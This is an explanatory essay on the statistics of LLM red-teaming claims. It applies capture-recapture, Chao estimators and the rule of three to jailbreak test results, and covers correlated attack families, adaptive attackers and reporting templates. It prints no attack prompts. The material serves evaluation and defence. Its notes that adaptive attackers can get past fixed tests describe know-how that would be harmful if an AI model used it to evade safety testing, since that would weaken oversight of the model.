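The first claim is the easiest to make and the least informative. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a coverage score as the number of threat categories, out of six, that a run activates, so one success in each category earns the same score as a thousand in each. A list of techniques can also include attacks that a team rebuilt so badly that they would fail on any model, so each attack needs to have succeeded on at least one model, such as an older one.

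The main difficulty with the second claim is that a test set may not resemble what people send. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts had a word similarity of 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, so this doesn't show how much the test sets differ from actual attackers' requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests.

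The third claim is usually weaker than it sounds. If a suite finds 9 of 10 known weaknesses, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The known weaknesses are also likely to be the easier ones to find, since someone has already found them. Most readers want to know what share of all weaknesses the suite has found, including unknown ones. Statistical methods can estimate this share, but only under conditions that red-teaming suites rarely meet.

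### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. In the capture-recapture method, they catch some fish, mark them, release them and later take a second catch. Suppose they mark 50 fish, and 10 of the 40 fish in the second catch have marks. Marked fish then seem to make up a quarter of the population, so the lake holds about 200. If the two catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish and have $m$ in common, the estimate is

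$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after two people inspect a program. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that the inspectors must work independently and that someone must record which defects they both found.

In the running example, the behaviours that each attack breaks can serve as one sample in a capture-recapture estimate. A breaks 42, B breaks 40 and they share 38, so the estimated number of breakable behaviours is 42 × 40 / 38, or about 44. However, the four attacks together have already broken 64. C breaks 23 and shares only 8 with A, which gives 42 × 23 / 8, or about 121, although the test set has only 100 behaviours. The other four pairs give estimates from 42 to 115.

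Both errors come from using A's successes to judge how thorough the other attack is. B breaks 90% of the behaviours that A breaks, so the calculation implies that B found 90% of all breakable behaviours, leaving very few to find. But B breaks so many of A's behaviours because it resembles A. C breaks only 19% of the behaviours that A breaks, so the calculation implies that C's 23 successes are 19% of all breakable behaviours, although C does better on the behaviours that A fails to break.

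The method requires the two attacks to succeed independently of each other. The estimate is too low if they tend to succeed on the same behaviours, and too high if they tend to succeed on different ones. It can be too low simply because some behaviours are harder for both attacks. In a test set of 100 behaviours, the estimate exceeds 100 exactly when phi is negative, as it is for A and C.

False successes also push the estimate up, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of formalised mathematics, works out the simple case where the first list is complete and correct. The estimate is then the true total divided by the share of entries on the second list that are real. If one in six of those entries is false, the estimate is 1.2 times the true total.

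The estimate of 44 from A and B is best read as the number of behaviours this kind of role play could break over repeated runs, because B behaves so much like another run of A. Two runs of A broke 42 and 41 behaviours and shared 38, which gives an estimate of 45 for the number A could break if the team kept rerunning it.

### Rare species and program paths

With more samples, ecologists can estimate how many species they have missed from the number that have turned up only once or twice. If many species have appeared just once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all.

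Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find ones that make other software crash. Each input plays the part of an animal caught in a survey, and each path that an input takes through the software is a species. Suppose $n$ inputs have revealed $S$ paths, of which $f_1$ have appeared once and $f_2$ twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new path is $f_1/n$. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths is

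$$\hat S = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer ran on an image-processing program for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had appeared once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of all paths. After 24 hours, the estimate was 98%, and Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop there.

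The two percentages imply totals of about 6,400 and 5,200 paths. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. By that final figure, it had found 91% of the paths after 12 hours and 94% after 24, so the first estimate understated how complete the search was and the second overstated it. Errors of this size are tolerable for deciding whether to run a fuzzer for another day, but they matter more if a developer wants to tell the public that testing was 98% complete.

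Even an accurate estimate would apply only to paths that this fuzzer could reach. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing reasoning to deployed machine-learning systems to estimate how much of their use falls in situations with too few examples. That estimate also depends on the sample resembling the system's real use.

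### Chao2 on the four attacks

An outcome table calls for a version named Chao2, which treats each attack as one sample that can contain many species. Let $t$ be the number of attacks, $S$ the number of behaviours broken, $Q_1$ the number broken by exactly one attack, and $Q_2$ the number broken by exactly two:

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao2}} = S + \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}.$$

| Attacks | Behaviours broken | Broken by one attack | Broken by two | Chao2 estimate | Share apparently found |
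|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 62 | 47 | 7 | 167 | 37% |
| A, B, C, D | 64 | 23 | 29 | 71 | 90% |

Adding B reveals only two new behaviours. B also repeats 26 successes that only A had achieved, which moves them from the "one attack" column to the "two" column and makes the search look almost complete. A team could push the estimate even closer to 100% by adding more copies of A.

Based on the same counts, the next attack should break about $Q_1/t$ new behaviours, which is the average number that each attack breaks and no other does. This estimate is about 16 for a suite of A, C and D, and about 6 when B is added.

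Chao2 assumes that each attack is drawn independently from one pool, and that every draw has the same chance of breaking a given behaviour. If the team had picked four prompts at random from a public collection full of role play, near-copies such as A and B would be typical of the pool, and it would be reasonable to estimate that the next prompt from the collection would break 6 new behaviours. That estimate would still not be reliable for a technique missing from the collection. If the team instead chose B because it had already seen A work, the draws were not independent, and the estimate would not be justified even for the next prompt from the collection.

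*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake et al., 2025) proposes checking whether an estimate changes much when a fuzzing team changes how much testing counts as one sample, for example from 15 minutes to an hour. The choice is arbitrary, so a reliable estimate shouldn't depend on it much. A red team can run the same check by combining variants into families. If A and B count as one role-play sample, the suite has three samples, with 49 behaviours broken by one and 7 broken by two, and the estimate rises from 71 to 178. The model and the attacks haven't changed, so neither estimate deserves much trust.

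### When the estimators fail

Recent results from fuzzing differ even on the direction of the error. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations found the estimates tend to be too low. One possible reason is that modern fuzzers learn from their own results and quickly find paths near those they already know, so the draws in the sample are no longer independent. Most red-teamers also work this way. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that Böhme and colleagues showed, in related work, that the usual methods greatly underestimate the remaining risk of undiscovered bugs in this kind of fuzzing.

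Later in 2026, much the same group reported that the standard estimators are inaccurate, unstable and often too high. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) used seven programs to test six statistical models of how discoveries accumulate. The model that best fitted the discoveries estimated the total no better than the standard methods did. A good fit to the weaknesses already found therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how many remain. Estimates can also be too high or too low, so a team can't correct them with a fixed adjustment.

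Some researchers have proposed waiting to trust the estimate until the number of species seen once falls to the number seen twice. Attanayake and colleagues designed an experiment to test this rule. The rule would be misleading in the running example. The full suite passes, with 23 behaviours broken by one attack and 29 by two, but only because it includes B. Without B, the numbers are 47 and 7.

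The clearest demonstration of silent failure comes from a different use of capture-recapture. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tried to count the AI agent actions missing from every log. Each run replayed 24 recorded sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in total. Partway through, Theodoro shut down the components that passed on the log entries and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so two logs lost entries in the same outage. A third record, of the state in which the agents left their environment, instead missed actions that later ones had undone or overwritten.

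When Theodoro compared the logs with this third record, the 95% confidence interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. With the two logs alone, it did so in only 10, and the estimates were too low by 54 actions on average. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them as failures would lower the better result to 269 of 300. In a separate simulation, the share of correct intervals fell from about 95% to 19% when the logs were slightly more likely to lose the actions that the third record couldn't show. The intervals hardly widened, so a reader would have had no warning of the drop.

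Theodoro concludes that people have to check the conditions by examining how a system produces its records, since they can't detect a problem from the estimate itself. A red team would need two groups of testers who work separately, draw on a wide range of techniques and use the same definition of a finding. The weaknesses that one group misses must also be as easy for the other group to find as the weaknesses the first group found. If both groups learned their methods from the same papers, they will miss the same things, as the two logs did. Few teams can rule this out, so teams should present any estimate of undiscovered weaknesses as a rough guide, along with the results for other pairs of samples. In the running example, reporting the range of 42 to 121 would show readers how little the method can establish.

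### When no attack succeeds

These estimators need successes to work with. On the best-defended models there may be none, and a different calculation applies. If each of $n$ independent tests has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that they all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no successes in 1,000 independent tests, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, 1,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate could still be well below 0.3%.

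Kaur uses this calculation to show which claims a test of a given size can support. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean result bounds the failure rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174, if the prompts are independent. That is informative about failures that happen 1% of the time. But if the true rate is one in a thousand, there is a 59% chance that none of the 520 prompts produces a failure, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the rate is lower. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the true rate were one in ten thousand.

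The rule also assumes that the judge recognises every success. If it recognises only 80% of them, the bound for 1,000 tests rises from 0.3% to almost 0.4%. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, makes the same point about fuzzing, where any guarantee covers only the kinds of fault the checking program can detect.

Readers also need to know what counts as one test. Kaur notes that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last reply, has run one test, not 100. If five such campaigns, each started afresh by a different person, all fail, the exact formula gives a bound of 45%, so the next expert could still have almost an even chance of breaking the model.

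Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar confusion. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, stated that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and a user receives one at a time. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate users would have experienced.

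Finally, a failed attack is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have succeeded on an unsafe model. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time on models too weak to release and 10% of the time on acceptable ones. A failure is then nine times as likely on an acceptable model as on a weak one. If the success rates were 90% and 85%, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely, and five failed campaigns would together be weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. Kaur therefore asks teams to run the same procedure on a model they know to be vulnerable and publish the result. The success rate on acceptable models is harder to measure because someone must first decide which models are acceptable.

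### Tests that fail together

Tests in a suite are rarely independent. If one prompt in a family fails, the others are more likely to fail too, so 50 failures in one family are weaker evidence than 50 failures in 50 families. The formula for the effective number of similar attacks carries over to tests. If $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, $n$ tests in groups of $m$ have an effective sample size of

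$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If a suite has 1,000 tests in 20 families of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 within families, its effective sample size is 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. The approximate bound then rises from 0.3% to 7.7%.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies smoothly from family to family. In this model, with a correlation of 0.5, if every earlier test in a family has failed, the second test is 1/2 as likely to succeed as the first was, the third 1/3 as likely, and the fiftieth 1/50 as likely. Counting the first test as 1, these fractions add up to about 4.5, so each family is worth about 4.5 independent tests. The 20 families together are worth about 90, which gives a bound of 3.3%.

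The bound depends on how the families differ, which the correlation alone doesn't determine. At a correlation of 0.5, the bound can be as low as 0.6% or as high as 7.5%. It is highest when the attacks in most families never work and those in a few families work about half the time. This pattern is quite plausible for jailbreaks, so 7.7% is a sensible figure to report when the team has no evidence for a milder one.

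When no attack succeeds, the results contain no information about the correlation. Under Kaur's proposed reporting template, teams give either an estimate from the run itself or an upper limit, but after a run with no successes they can give only the upper limit. The team can measure the correlation on an older or less protected model, though it may be different on the new one. It is safer to report the bound for several correlations. In this example, a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of 1.8%, and 0.9 gives 13.5%.

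Questions in the same group can be highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds its questions from a limited set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule averaged 0.90, so thousands of questions provided only as much information as about 130 independent ones. That figure comes from ordinary questions, not attacks, but many red-teaming suites also generate their prompts from a few templates. *Position* (2025) compared ways of calculating intervals for grouped questions and found that only a statistical model that included the groups had the right error rate at every sample size.

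If all 20 families use the same 50 requests, results will be correlated by request as well as by family. The calculation above doesn't account for the correlation by request.

### The pool that the bound describes

Whether a team needs to correct for families depends on how it chose the tests and on what it wants to say about them.

| How the team chose its 1,000 tests | What no successes shows, with 95% confidence |
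|---|---|
| Each test at random from the whole pool | At most 0.3% of the pool succeeds |
| 50 at random from each of 20 families | The average success rate in those 20 families is at most 0.3%, and the rate in any one named family is at most 6% |
| 20 families at random from the pool, then 50 tests at random from each | At most about 7.7% of the pool succeeds, if the correlation is 0.5 |
| By hand | These 1,000 tests failed |

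In the first row, the simple bound holds no matter how similar the tests are, because the independence comes from the random draws. A team that can generate tests from its whole pool should therefore draw them one at a time. This gives a bound about 25 times lower than drawing the same number of tests in whole families.

FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks tested both random variants and variants chosen by an expert. None of the 1,000 random variants worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so at most about 0.3% of what the program generates would pass FAR.AI's test in a given domain. If all of the more than 10<sup>8</sup> possible combinations were equally likely, that would still allow for 300,000 working variants. The study's lower bounds on cost also apply only to variants the program generates. The expert's 500 variants failed too, but they weren't drawn at random, so 3/500 isn't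 a valid upper bound on the share that would work.

Hand-picked tests can still be better evidence in practice. On the two weaker models in that study, the expert's variants succeeded far more often than the random ones, so their failure on a stronger model is more surprising. This argument depends on the expert's record, so the team should present that record instead of a percentage that looks like a statistical result.

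A bound also applies only to the mixture of requests in the test pool. Kaur gives a simple proof that it needn't hold in real use. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test pool and almost all of what users send. The test will probably find no failures, but the model will fail nearly every user. To apply a bound to real use, a team needs evidence that users send a similar mixture of requests to the one in the test pool.

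Attackers who adapt their methods to a defence have often broken defences that had passed fixed tests, including 12 in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). A claim based on fixed tests therefore can't cover attackers who can change an attack after seeing it fail. Running more tests from the same pool doesn't help, because these attackers don't draw from the pool at random. If 0.1% of the attacks in the pool work, an attacker who can tell which failures came close may find those attacks quickly, or may invent one outside the pool.

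### What evaluators report

Published reports seldom contain enough information for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents reported how the tests depended on one another.

Existing safety frameworks seem to address whether a model's good behaviour extends beyond particular prompts more directly than they address sample size or the match between tests and real use. This is true of the three that Kaur considered: the evaluations by METR, an independent evaluator; the UK AI Security Institute's programme; and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Kaur attributes this to a lack of standards across the field.

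Software certification has had the same gap. In 2018, Böhme described a certification scheme for medical devices that included fuzzing but did not specify how much was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable. Individual security researchers decided when to stop fuzzing, mostly from experience.

Kaur's template is a researcher's proposal and not an official requirement, but developers already have most of the information that it asks for. The entries that matter most for a claim about coverage are:

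- the attack procedure, and what counts as one test
- the exact numbers of tests and successes, and the number of responses per prompt
- the correlation within groups of tests
- the upper bound, with and without an allowance for that correlation
- the procedure's success rate on a model known to be vulnerable
- the success rate of attack families held out from the rest
- the smallest difference that the test was designed to detect, fixed in advance

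The template has no entry for the judge's error rates or for how the team selected its tests. Either can change the bound more than a few hundred extra prompts would, so a report should include both.

### Two claims about the same results

Suppose a team has a documented pool of 400 attack families. It draws 20 at random, draws 50 tests at random from each, and runs them on version 3 of a model. None succeeds. A weak claim would be:

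> Our red team covered 20 attack families with more than 1,000 attempts and had a 0% success rate, which shows that the model is robust to jailbreaks.

"Covered" suggests that the team exhausted those families, when it tried 50 tests from each. The 0% describes the sample but reads like a property of the model, and "robust to jailbreaks" includes adaptive attackers and techniques that the team never tried. "More than 1,000" also replaces an exact number with a vague one. With the same results, and the two extra measurements that this section recommends, the team could write:

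> We drew 20 attack families at random from our published pool of 400 and ran 50 randomly chosen tests from each on version 3, with its release filters in place. None of the 1,000 tests succeeded. On version 2, which had no filters, 31% of the same tests succeeded, and results within a family had a correlation of about 0.5. Our judge detected 90% of the successes that people had labelled. If that correlation and detection rate also hold for version 3, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 9% of the tests in the pool would succeed. All the attacks were fixed in advance. The result does not cover techniques outside the pool or attackers who adapt to the model.
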